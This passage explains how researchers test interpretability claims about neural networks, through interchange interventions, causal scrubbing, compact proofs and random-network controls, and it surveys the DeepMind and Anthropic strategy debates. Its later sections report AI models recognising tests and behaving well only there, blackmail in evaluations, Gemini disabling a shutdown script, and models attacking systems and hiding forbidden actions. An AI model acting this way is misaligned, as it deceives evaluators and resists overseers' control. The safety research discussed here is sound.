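Rudin seems to be right about decisions that depend on a modest number of named, noisy measurements. A bank that wants to use a black box for loans should first show that the black box beats a good readable model by enough to justify the loss of transparency. Chatbots and photo search have no readable model to switch to, so anyone who wants an explanation has to study the trained network. Rudin's warning about simplified explanations still applies to that work.

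Many decisions involve both kinds of data. A loan application may include a letter as well as figures. The bank could have a language model extract the applicant's income and debts from the letter, and then use a short, readable rule to make the decision. Nobody could follow exactly how the language model extracted the figures, but a clerk could check them against the letter.

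## Testing an explanation and ruling out its rivals

A clerk can check a figure against a letter, but no document records how a network works. Researchers have to test an explanation on the network itself. A network that adds three digits is enough to show how most of the tests work. It has three hidden neurons and no ReLUs:

h₁ = x + y

h₂ = z

h₃ = x

output = h₁ + h₂ + 0·h₃

Suppose someone proposes that the network stores the sum of the first two numbers in h₁, keeps the third number in h₂, and then adds h₁ and h₂. The weights show that this is right. In a large network nobody could tell by looking at the weights, so it matters which tests would have confirmed the explanation.

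### Predictions and ablations

The simplest test measures how well someone can predict a neuron's activations or a network's outputs from a description of it. Passing shows that the description fits the inputs tried, but not that the network uses what the description mentions. For example, the description "the first number" predicts h₃ perfectly, but h₃ has no effect on the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about probes, using a small network in which a probe finds information that doesn't affect the answer.

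In a stronger test, researchers fix everything outside a circuit at zero or at its average value and measure how close the outputs stay to those of the full network. If they stay close, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on the inputs tested. The circuit of h₁ and h₂ passes, but this doesn't show what either neuron represents.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) adds two requirements. The behaviour should depend on the circuit rather than on the rest of the model, and the circuit should have no unnecessary parts. The paper uses statistical tests to check six published circuits against all three requirements. Two of the circuits could lose 20% of their connections with little effect, so they had unnecessary parts.

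Ablation scores also depend on details such as whether researchers fix a part at zero or at its average, as the counting XOR network showed. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites work by Miller and colleagues in which seemingly trivial choices of this kind greatly changed the scores of language model circuits. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), researchers can also find a substantially different circuit if they replace some examples of a concept with equivalent ones.

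### Swapping a partial sum

To test what a part represents, researchers can use an interchange intervention. This is a form of activation patching in which they must use the explanation to predict the output before copying the activation. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates this method with the inputs (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 6).

1. Work through the proposed algorithm on (1, 3, 5). The first partial sum is 4 and the answer is 9.
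2. Work through it on (4, 5, 6). The first partial sum is 9.
3. Return to (1, 3, 5), but use 9 as the first partial sum. The algorithm now gives 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on (1, 3, 5) with h₁ copied from its run on (4, 5, 6). If h₁ holds the first partial sum, the output should be 14.

Our network gives 14. A rival network with h₁ = x and h₂ = y + z also adds perfectly, but the same copy gives 4 + 8 = 12, so the explanation fails for the rival.

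A single swap can produce the predicted output even when the explanation is wrong. Geiger and colleagues use (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) in their example, for which the algorithm predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. But a neuron that held y + z would also give 12, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Each number in the second input is 3 larger than its counterpart in the first, so the result is the same whichever two the neuron adds. The full test therefore covers every pair of inputs, which for three digits means a million swaps. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

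If h₁ passes every swap, it contains x + y and the network uses it as a partial sum. The test also rules out any use of z in h₁, because if h₁ used z, copying it would carry over some of the other input's z and the swap would fail. When all the variables in an algorithm match parts of a network in this way, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

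Geiger and colleagues tried this on a harder task, in which a model reads two artificial sentences and decides whether the first implies or contradicts the second. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A model based on the language model BERT was right 88% of the time, and an LSTM, an older type of network, was right 46% of the time. The proposed algorithm compares matching phrases in the two sentences and then combines the results. The swaps showed that the BERT model partly followed this algorithm, while the LSTM showed no sign of it.

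Someone still has to decide which part of the network to match with which variable. Stanford AI Lab calls the number of possibilities astronomical and uses probes to narrow them down. Another way to make a network readable by design is to train it to pass the swap tests, so that a chosen part comes to hold a chosen variable.

### Scrambling what should not matter

An explanation also implies that many changes inside a network should not affect its behaviour. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a method of the same name that makes those changes and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

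In our network, the explanation implies that only x + y matters at h₁, so for the input (1, 3, 5) we can take h₁ from any input whose first two numbers add up to 4, such as (4, 0, 9). We can take h₂ from any input that ends in 5, such as (7, 7, 5), and h₃ from any input at all. If we make all three replacements at once, the output is still 4 + 5 = 9. The rival network, which adds y and z first, would give 4 + 12 = 16.

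In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues test a complete hypothesis about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it. The test measures how much of the model's performance remains after many random replacements. Suppose the loss is normally 1, rises to 3 if everything is scrambled, and is 1.5 after scrubbing. The explanation then accounts for three quarters of the difference between 1 and 3. Redwood used the method to refine explanations of how a small language model continues patterns from earlier in a text and how another network checks sequences of brackets.

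A pass shows that the details left out of an explanation don't matter much on average. But an explanation that includes every detail as important leaves nothing to replace, so it gets a perfect score without explaining anything. The score therefore means little without knowing how much the explanation leaves out. An average can also hide rare inputs on which the explanation fails badly.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

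A proof can cover those rare inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible lists. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, so most of its attention goes to the largest number, which it copies to the output.

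The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every list, which takes a huge amount of computation but no understanding of the model. A compact proof uses an explanation of the model to reduce the computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the tool as a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. A mistaken explanation can weaken this guarantee or lengthen the proof, but it can't make the figure too high, because the program assumes the worst case for everything it hasn't checked.

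One shortcut relies on how the head averages information. A model must be right on a given list if it is right on every list made up of that list's largest number, its last number and one other number from it, so the program only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers. In shorter proofs, the program can also treat many lists together, because the attention a number receives hardly depends on the last number in the list.

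| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also treat similar lists together | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of the worst case | 34.9% | 2 million |

The guarantees are weak because the programs have to assume the worst case. When Gross and colleagues ablated the part of attention that depends on a number's position in the list, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. An ablation study could stop there, but a proof has to allow for every way that part might cause a mistake, and it can't assume that small errors cancel out. A hundred errors of size 1 typically add up to about 10 if their signs are random, but to 100 if they all have the same sign. In one version of the proof, the worst case was orders of magnitude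 larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

Even so, the guarantees partly reflect how well the explanation fits a model. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for models whose attention more closely followed the simple pattern described above.

A compact proof gives the strongest result of any of these tests, because its guarantee holds for all possible inputs. But the guarantee is about the network's accuracy, so it doesn't show that the explanation is the only one that fits. Gross and colleagues found that their proofs gave them no really new insights. It isn't yet clear whether the approach can work for networks with MLPs and many layers, where more errors add up.

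### Several explanations that all pass

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues work through a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1, so either neuron alone is enough to produce the correct output.

| Circuit | Outputs for inputs 0 and 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
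|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (the full network) | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only, with B fixed at 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only, with A fixed at 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three circuits pass the ablation test. We can't just choose the smallest, because A and B are equally small and interchangeable. Forcing each neuron to 1 singles out the circuit with both neurons, because only that circuit then matches the network every time. We knew which interventions to try here, but finding the ones that separate the candidates in a large network is an unsolved problem.

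Researchers can list every candidate explanation only in very small networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did so for MLPs trained on simple logical tasks. In one network that computes XOR, they found 85 different circuits that reproduced its behaviour without error. They also started from candidate algorithms, looked for parts of the network that behaved like the algorithms' variables, and found 159 perfect matches. Larger networks had even more explanations.

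One circuit can also have several interpretations. In the counting XOR network, h₁ counts the inputs that are on, and h₂ is 1 when both are on. We could also read h₁ as "at least one", h₂ as "both", and the output as "at least one but not both". If we copy h₁ from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1), the network outputs 2. The counting interpretation predicts 2, and the logical one predicts 1. The logical interpretation fails if the numbers have to match exactly, but it passes every possible swap if any output above one half counts as 1. Identifiability, meaning whether the evidence singles out one explanation, therefore depends on what counts as a match.

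XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases where rival explanations could differ, and the counts of 85 and 159 shouldn't be applied to language models. But similar problems occur in language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families, using ordinary questions. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

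*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The argument relies on features sharing directions and on the right answer having a clear lead over the others. If six components each add one point to the right answer's lead, and a lead of three is enough, then any three of them form a sufficient circuit. There are 20 such circuits, and each shares no components with the circuit formed by the other three. Large models have far more ways to combine their parts.

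### When the mapping does the work

The interchange test has another weakness. A variable may be spread across several neurons, so researchers usually look for it in a combination of neurons. They apply a mapping that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, swap one part of that list, and reverse the mapping.

Take a network whose hidden neurons hold x, y and z, and whose output is their sum. We can rewrite the activations as x + y, x − y and z. For the input (1, 3, 5), this gives 4, −2 and 5. If we replace the 4 with 9, the value of x + y for the input (4, 5, 6), and reverse the mapping, the hidden activations become 3.5, 5.5 and 5, which add up to 14. The algorithm that adds x and y first gives the same output as the network for this swap and every other. The algorithm that adds y and z first also does so if we use a different mapping, although the network never forms either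 partial sum.

That mapping is linear, which means that it uses only weighted sums. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the mapping, any network passes the test for any algorithm that solves the task. Their proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
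- At every layer, some set of activations would produce any given output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network itself solves the task.

If a layer keeps all the information about the input, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from the layer's activations and compute any variable the algorithm uses. After a swap, the mapping can also produce activations that make the network give the predicted output. The network then passes the test even though the mapping is carrying out the algorithm.

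Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such mappings in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names. When the mapping was complicated, language models with random weights passed almost every swap, although they couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

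However, the mapping failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. This suggests that it had partly memorised the names, and that researchers should test mappings on inputs that differ in kind from the training examples. Linear mappings also behaved more sensibly, coming close to a perfect score only once the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings for this reason. They advise restricting the choice to linear mappings only when there is reason to believe that the model stores the variable linearly.

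### Explanations of random networks

A network with random weights makes a good control because it has learned nothing that a method could discover. The 2018 tests of saliency maps used this control, and other methods have since also given similar results for trained and random networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of many sizes. In many settings, automatic interpretability scores for the features were similar for trained and random models.

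Méloux and colleagues trained linear probes to tell from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive, and did the same for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which vectors tend to go with positive reviews. The probe's success therefore shows that the activations contain information from the input, but not that the model learned to work out whether a review was positive.

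In another experiment, they tried to predict the location of places from a different model's activations. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, but only about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the last layers. The trained model therefore seems to have learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

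The first part of their remedy is to make this comparison routine. A researcher applies the same method to a number of random networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even 20 random networks can be enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, since the lowest possible p is then 1/21, or about 0.048. Researchers can also randomise only the layers after the word vectors, as in the geography experiment, to test what those layers add. They can shuffle the labels to test whether the method would find a pattern even where none exists.

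The second part is to report uncertainty. Instead of showing a single circuit, a researcher can repeat the analysis with different examples, random seeds and settings, and report how much the explanation changes.

The third part is to compare the explanation with rivals. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure mistakes. The error of an explanation is then

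average over the questions of (difference between the network's answer and the explanation's answer)

If several explanations share the lowest error, researchers should report all of them. If one of them is exactly right, adding questions can rule out rivals but never introduce new ones. In the network with neurons A and B, three circuits fit the ordinary inputs, but only one also fit the two forced changes.

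These are sensible demands, and several need little extra computation. But beating a random network shows only that a method has found something that training produced, and several incompatible explanations could all pass this test. The paper's experiments also cover only probes, so they don't show how well the remedy works for circuits. Méloux and colleagues don't intend the remedy for exploratory work, which aims to produce ideas worth testing.

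### Does it matter if there are several?

Some rival explanations don't need to be ruled out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that one can always get another faithful circuit by adding a variable that doesn't affect the output, or by rewriting a variable in different units and adjusting the next step to match. Similarly, the network that adds x, y and z all at once doesn't add any two of them first, so the rival algorithms are different ways of writing the same sum.

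*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses a broader, pragmatic version of this reply, in which an explanation only has to help people predict and control a network, and it doesn't matter if other explanations would do so equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) supports the reply by arguing that circuits with different parts can carry out the same computation. But *Explanation Multiplicity* measured what its own rival circuits did and found that they were not interchangeable.

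The reply works if the explanations predict the same result for every intervention that someone cares about. In the example of neurons A and B, someone who only wants to predict the output can use either circuit. But if the output is a dangerous behaviour that an engineer wants to stop, the explanation that mentions only A wrongly implies that switching off A will be enough, when the network will carry on using B. Méloux and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which other parts of a language model made up for a part that the researchers had removed.

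## What makes an explanation satisfactory

An explanation can pass every test and still be useless. The full list of a network's weights predicts every output, passes every swap test and omits nothing, but researchers have always had the weights and still want an explanation. Philosophers of science have debated since the 1940s what else a good explanation needs, and neural network researchers have drawn heavily on their work.

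### Four views of one mistake

The sparse model that Gao and colleagues trained on code sometimes closes a list inside a list with one bracket instead of two. Its circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a high average makes the model write two closing brackets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and that the cut-off is 0.15. In a text of 10 tokens, a plain list has an average of 0.1 and a nested list has 0.2, so the model gets both right. A nested list of 40 tokens has an average of 0.05, so the model writes one bracket. What would explain this mistake?

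Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the particular circumstances. For example, attention weights add to 1, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens gives each a weight of 1/n. This rule, together with the length of the list, the two opening brackets and the cut-off, lets us deduce that the model will write one bracket. The general premise has to be a law, not a coincidence. *Evaluating Explanations* contrasts the law that heated gases expand at constant pressure with the claim that everyone on a certain school board in 1964 was bald, which could only be true by chance.

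The trouble is that deduction also works backwards. If we know the average is 0.05 and there are two opening brackets, we can deduce that the list has 40 tokens, but the average doesn't explain why the list is that long.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) avoids this problem by asking what would change if someone intervened. Shortening the list to 10 tokens makes the model write two brackets. Raising the average inside the network to 0.2 also makes it write two brackets, but the list stays 40 tokens long. So the length explains the average, not the other way round. On this view, we can explain the model's behaviour without looking inside the network, since shortening the list is already an intervention.

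Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver would want a fuller explanation. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), they argued that biologists explain something by describing its parts, what they do and how their organisation produces the result from start to finish. Here, such an explanation would describe the neuron that detects opening brackets, the head that averages its signal and the later step that compares the average with the cut-off.

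Philip Kitcher argued in *Explanatory Unification* (1981) that scientists explain by deriving many facts from a few patterns of reasoning. The averaging circuit is also a good explanation by this standard, because the same steps account for the right answers on short lists and the wrong ones on long lists.

| Proposed explanation | Deduction from laws | Intervention | Mechanism | Unification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
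| "This model always gets such lists wrong" | Only if the pattern is a law | No | No | Hardly |
| "The list is too long, and the model would get a shorter one right" | Incomplete without a law | Yes | No | A little |
| The averaging circuit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Few explanations satisfy all four views like this. McCracken and colleagues' description of modular addition covers several kinds of network, which counts in its favour on Kitcher's view. But it leaves out how each network does the arithmetic, which Machamer, Darden and Craver would want to know.

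### Are there explanations inside a network?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mostly side with the view that explanations describe mechanisms. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

- It is model-level, so it concerns the network itself and not the software around it, such as the tools a language model can use.
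- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network, not just to ideas that help people predict what it will do.
- It is causal-mechanistic, so it follows the process from cause to effect without gaps. A correlation isn't enough, and neither is a purpose, such as the heart being for pumping blood.
- It is falsifiable, so it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

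The averaging circuit meets all four. A heat map doesn't, because it leaves out the steps between the input and the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also suggest that a well-known explanation of grokking is not ontic. Varma and colleagues had proposed that networks switch from memorising to a general solution because the general one is more efficient, but this efficiency is a quantity they hypothesised, not a part of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that an explanation can be useful without meeting the definition.

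The model-level condition leaves out much of what people worry about. "Though models may think, only systems behave," they write. When several AI agents work together, studying one network may explain their joint behaviour no better than studying one bird explains a flock.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. A pendulum's motion is regular, so one equation and a starting position can replace a long list of measurements. Training data contain regularities too, and a network that does well on new data must have picked up some of them. Its internal steps then form an implicit explanation of its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. Matching the outputs is not enough, so "compare the two inputs"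 is a poor explanation of the counting XOR network.

This argument fits the networks that learned modular addition very well. It is less helpful for a network that has memorised its answers or relies on many unreliable rules of thumb. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that such networks exist and that their internal steps might not be very interesting. They also hold that each network's implicit explanation is unique, but the cross-reference to their argument for this is broken in the published paper. The full sequence of activations on a given input is certainly unique, but every readable explanation has to simplify it, and different simplifications produce rival explanations.

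### Studying a network like an organism

Kästner and Crook focus more on how researchers look for explanations than on how to define them. They criticise what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers pick a different method for each audience and situation. This strategy has had successes. For example, some methods can tell people which changes to their data would have led to a different decision, which is a proper explanation on Woodward's view. But Kästner and Crook argue that many separate answers don't show how the whole system works, so they don't help anyone predict what it will do in a new situation.

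They would rather have researchers study the whole network, as biologists study an organism. They think the added safety justifies the extra time and labour. The European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to understand what those systems can and cannot do, and nobody can test every possible input.

Kästner and Crook give one example from CLIP, the image network that mistook an apple for a phone because of a written label. Ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this weakness, and they ask readers to imagine a similar one in an airport weapons scanner. The case is good evidence that looking inside a network can reveal dangers that tests miss. But it is weaker evidence that anyone needs to understand the whole network, because researchers only had to understand certain neurons to explain the mistake.

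### Choosing between explanations

Sometimes two explanations both seem valid but cannot both be true. This happened when two teams studied the same small mathematical task and proposed incompatible mechanisms. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi respond with a list of explanatory virtues, properties that should make an explanation more likely to be true. They take them from several traditions in the philosophy of science. These are the main ones:

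| Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | It fits the observations it was meant to explain |
| Precision | It makes narrow predictions that rule out a lot |
| Unification | It connects observations instead of treating each one separately |
| Consistency | It doesn't contradict itself |
| Simplicity | It is short, or needs few parts |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts new observations or helps with new tasks |
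| Being hard to vary | Small changes would make it worse |
| Lawfulness | It draws on general principles |

They give most of these a mathematical definition. For example, they measure how well an explanation connects the observations it was fitted to by

log( probability of all the observations together / product of their separate probabilities )

Suppose a model gets two long nested lists wrong. One person says it does as well as a coin toss on each list. Another says it either fails on all such lists or succeeds on all of them, with equal probability. Both people give each mistake a probability of 1/2, but the probability of the two mistakes together is 1/4 for the first person and 1/2 for the second. The formula gives log 1 = 0 for the first explanation and log 2 = 0.69 for the second.

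An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit increases

log(accuracy) − complexity

Adding an exception to cover one anomalous result improves an explanation's fit but also makes it more complex, so the exception is justified only if the better fit outweighs the added complexity. S2KAN makes a similar trade-off by penalizing every function in a formula.

Simplicity is harder to define. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes an activation with one entry from a dictionary of a million, and another uses two entries from a dictionary of a thousand. The first description is simpler if we count entries, but both are about 20 bits long, because it takes about 20 bits to pick one entry from a million and about 10 bits to pick each entry from a thousand. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, measuring description length instead of counting entries helped researchers avoid unwanted feature splitting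 and choose a dictionary size.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi used the list to assess four methods: clustering, sparse autoencoders, circuits and compact proofs. Compact proofs did well on many virtues, since they directly reward accuracy and simplicity, but none of the methods scored well on unification or lawfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare someone who catalogues a model's features to a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how beetles evolved. There are a few exceptions, such as the finding that the number of frequencies a network needs for modular addition grows with the logarithm of the modulus.

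The list is a useful reminder of what to look for, but it doesn't settle how much accuracy to give up for a simpler explanation. Simplicity is also a poor guide to the truth about complex networks. For the "if a then b else c" task, the simplest explanation is that either of two neurons can turn the output on. This is true of the hand-designed network but not of the trained one.

### Does a person have to be able to grasp it?

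An explanation, such as a set of ten-word descriptions of 286,000 neurons, can be true even if it is too long for anyone to read. A short description is not always an explanation, either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but usually no easier to understand. They think of an explanation as a compression that helps someone understand, so the best explanation depends on which concepts that person already has.

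Length alone may not be a serious obstacle. Programmers can work on software too large for anyone to hold in their head because they can study one part at a time and the parts interact in limited ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly allow people plenty of time, notes and software tools.

A worse obstacle would be alien concepts, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's term for concepts that a network relies on but that people could not understand with any amount of help. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the hope that few such concepts matter. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to how certain intelligent systems behave, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either form is true. They think interpretability would run into insurmountable problems if the weak form were false, and they ask other researchers to define it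 precisely and prove it. The small networks in this reference support optimism, but people already had the mathematics they needed to understand those networks.

An explanation that nobody can follow might still be useful. For example, a computer could turn it into a compact proof that a network is accurate, and people could then rely on the network without understanding it.

### Formulas whose variables mean nothing

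If a KAN curve is a perfect parabola in entry 1,207 of the residual stream, we can deduce the curve's output from the entry, and we know what would happen if the entry changed. That explains something, but not why the model answered "Austin" to a question about Dallas, because nobody knows what entry 1,207 has to do with Dallas.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the philosopher Harding's three conditions for activations to represent something. The activations must carry information about it, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to change the activations so that the network gets it wrong. In the network that adds three digits, h₁ meets all three conditions for the sum of the first two digits. h₃ carries information about the first digit but fails the second condition, because the network doesn't use that information.

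Applying the condition about use would have exposed a mistake about InceptionV1. Olah and Cammarata found a car detector in the network that seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons.

These conditions can test a proposed meaning, but someone has to propose it first. A variable without a name may still have a meaning that people can discover. If a KAN did compute relativistic velocities by adding rapidities, a physicist who had never heard of rapidity could notice that the network adds values of some quantity, work out how that quantity depends on velocity and name it. Until someone makes that connection, the formula only describes how some numbers depend on others.

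### How complete an explanation needs to be

Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a neural network only at a chosen level of precision. They add that people must also choose how to measure precision, and that both choices depend on the purpose of the interpretation.

| Purpose | What the explanation has to get right | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause of a fault | What to change to fix the fault | Everything else the model does |
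| Monitoring a model | A signal that stays reliable in use | How the signal arises |
| Discovering a law | The right variables and the form of the law | Quirks of the particular network |
| Guaranteeing safety | Everything that could cause harm, or a limit on its effect | Only what cannot matter |

To fix Claude's replies in Russian, Anthropic's researchers needed to find the faulty training examples, but they didn't need to understand how Claude speaks Russian. One KAN formula predicted the signature of knots slightly better than the mathematicians' formula, but it is useless as a law. Even a small gap in an explanation, such as not knowing that neuron B can do the same job as neuron A, can invalidate a guarantee about how a network will behave.

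### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced on 1 December 2025 that it no longer aimed to reverse engineer whole networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then choosing a task on today's models that shows whether a method helps. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve looking inside the model.

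The post's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail. The model misbehaved 0% of the time, but it had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team did not need to know how Sonnet recognised tests. The vector itself may have contained something that made the model behave badly. Google DeepMind doubts this but says researchers need to check for it.

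In another case, the DeepMind team explained a model's behaviour without looking inside it. While solving a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. This looked like a wish to survive. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. This explanation would satisfy Woodward but not Machamer, Darden and Craver.

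The team gives several reasons for the change:

- Today's models show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising tests and cheating on tasks.
- Progress towards full understanding had been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and other parts of a model often make up for a part that researchers remove.
- Models increasingly act over many steps and use tools, which most existing methods handle badly.
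- Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, might arrive within two to five years, so research that pays off soon is especially valuable.

The team also regretted how it had measured progress. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and reduced their error in reconstructing activations, but could not tell from the lower error what the autoencoders were useful for. It learned much more from practical tasks, such as the one on harmful requests, where simple probes outperformed the autoencoders. The autoencoders were still useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signals for whether a model recognises a person or place.

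Good results on practical tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that openly plan to lie would do well on a test full of such models but miss more careful deception, as the team acknowledges.

The team chose this strategy because it suspects that a network has some readable structure that drives its main behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect how well it performs. It is willing to leave the tail unexplained. The team's answer in the post to whether this means giving up is "Maybe?" It adds that, strictly speaking, it has given up on complete reverse engineering, though it still regards that goal as one bet among several.

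### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by taking them apart, but now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, while translating activations into words was going better. Anthropic now uses these translations to help monitor its models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

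Two of the reasons concern what models have started to do. First, AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Second, models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

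This makes part of DeepMind's advice look less reliable. Reading a model's reasoning was enough to explain why Gemini avoided shutdown, but it will work less well on models that write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey concludes that researchers urgently need better ways to monitor activations. That is a reason to look inside models, but not necessarily to understand them completely, since monitoring only requires a reliable signal.

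### The case for full understanding

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, the essay *an ambitious vision for interpretability* argued against lowering the goal. It said that many pragmatic methods will certainly stop working at some point, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough. A vector that suppresses one model's awareness of being tested might do something else in the next model. Someone who knew how the model recognises tests would have a better chance of noticing the change.

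The essay also disputes the claim that ambitious work lacks ways to measure progress. Nobody has a perfect definition of full understanding, it argues, but researchers can measure whether they are getting closer, and current methods are far from the maximum score. AI capabilities have likewise improved very quickly although the measures of them are imperfect. This is a fair reply, but DeepMind's experience with reconstruction error shows that a score can improve for a long time without anyone learning much.

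A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected to the demand for a foreseeable benefit, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of mechanics and evolution, especially before they had worked out the theories. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries and wants some researchers to pursue it, but thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it. The essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives examples of research into how networks work that later led to better networks. One is the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. This discovery helped researchers design new kinds of language model.

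Cammarata offers a different reason for hope, which is that the task may be easier than people thought. If most neurons have one clear function, researchers can study the network itself instead of an imperfect copy, and can use many AI agents to run the experiments. Cammarata calls an improved version of InceptionV1 "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand". DeepMind had listed superposition among the obstacles to reverse engineering, so if Cammarata is right, one of its reasons for changing course is weaker than it seemed. But one part of a model could still make up for another, and it would still be hard to follow an agent through hundreds of steps. InceptionV1 also only classifies images, which is much simpler than what a language model does.

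### Explanations that fail when they matter

Evidence from ordinary text may not be enough for either side. testingthewaters raised this objection to Goodfire's work on neurons, arguing that the field was originally meant to explain and anticipate unexpected harmful behaviour. Such behaviour often appears in situations unlike the training data, where an explanation confirmed on ordinary text is least reliable.

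Even if an explanation correctly predicts what a model does on 99.999% of inputs, an attacker who finds the exceptions can use them every time. Monitoring has the same weakness, because a monitor tested on ordinary conversations may miss the rare one that matters.

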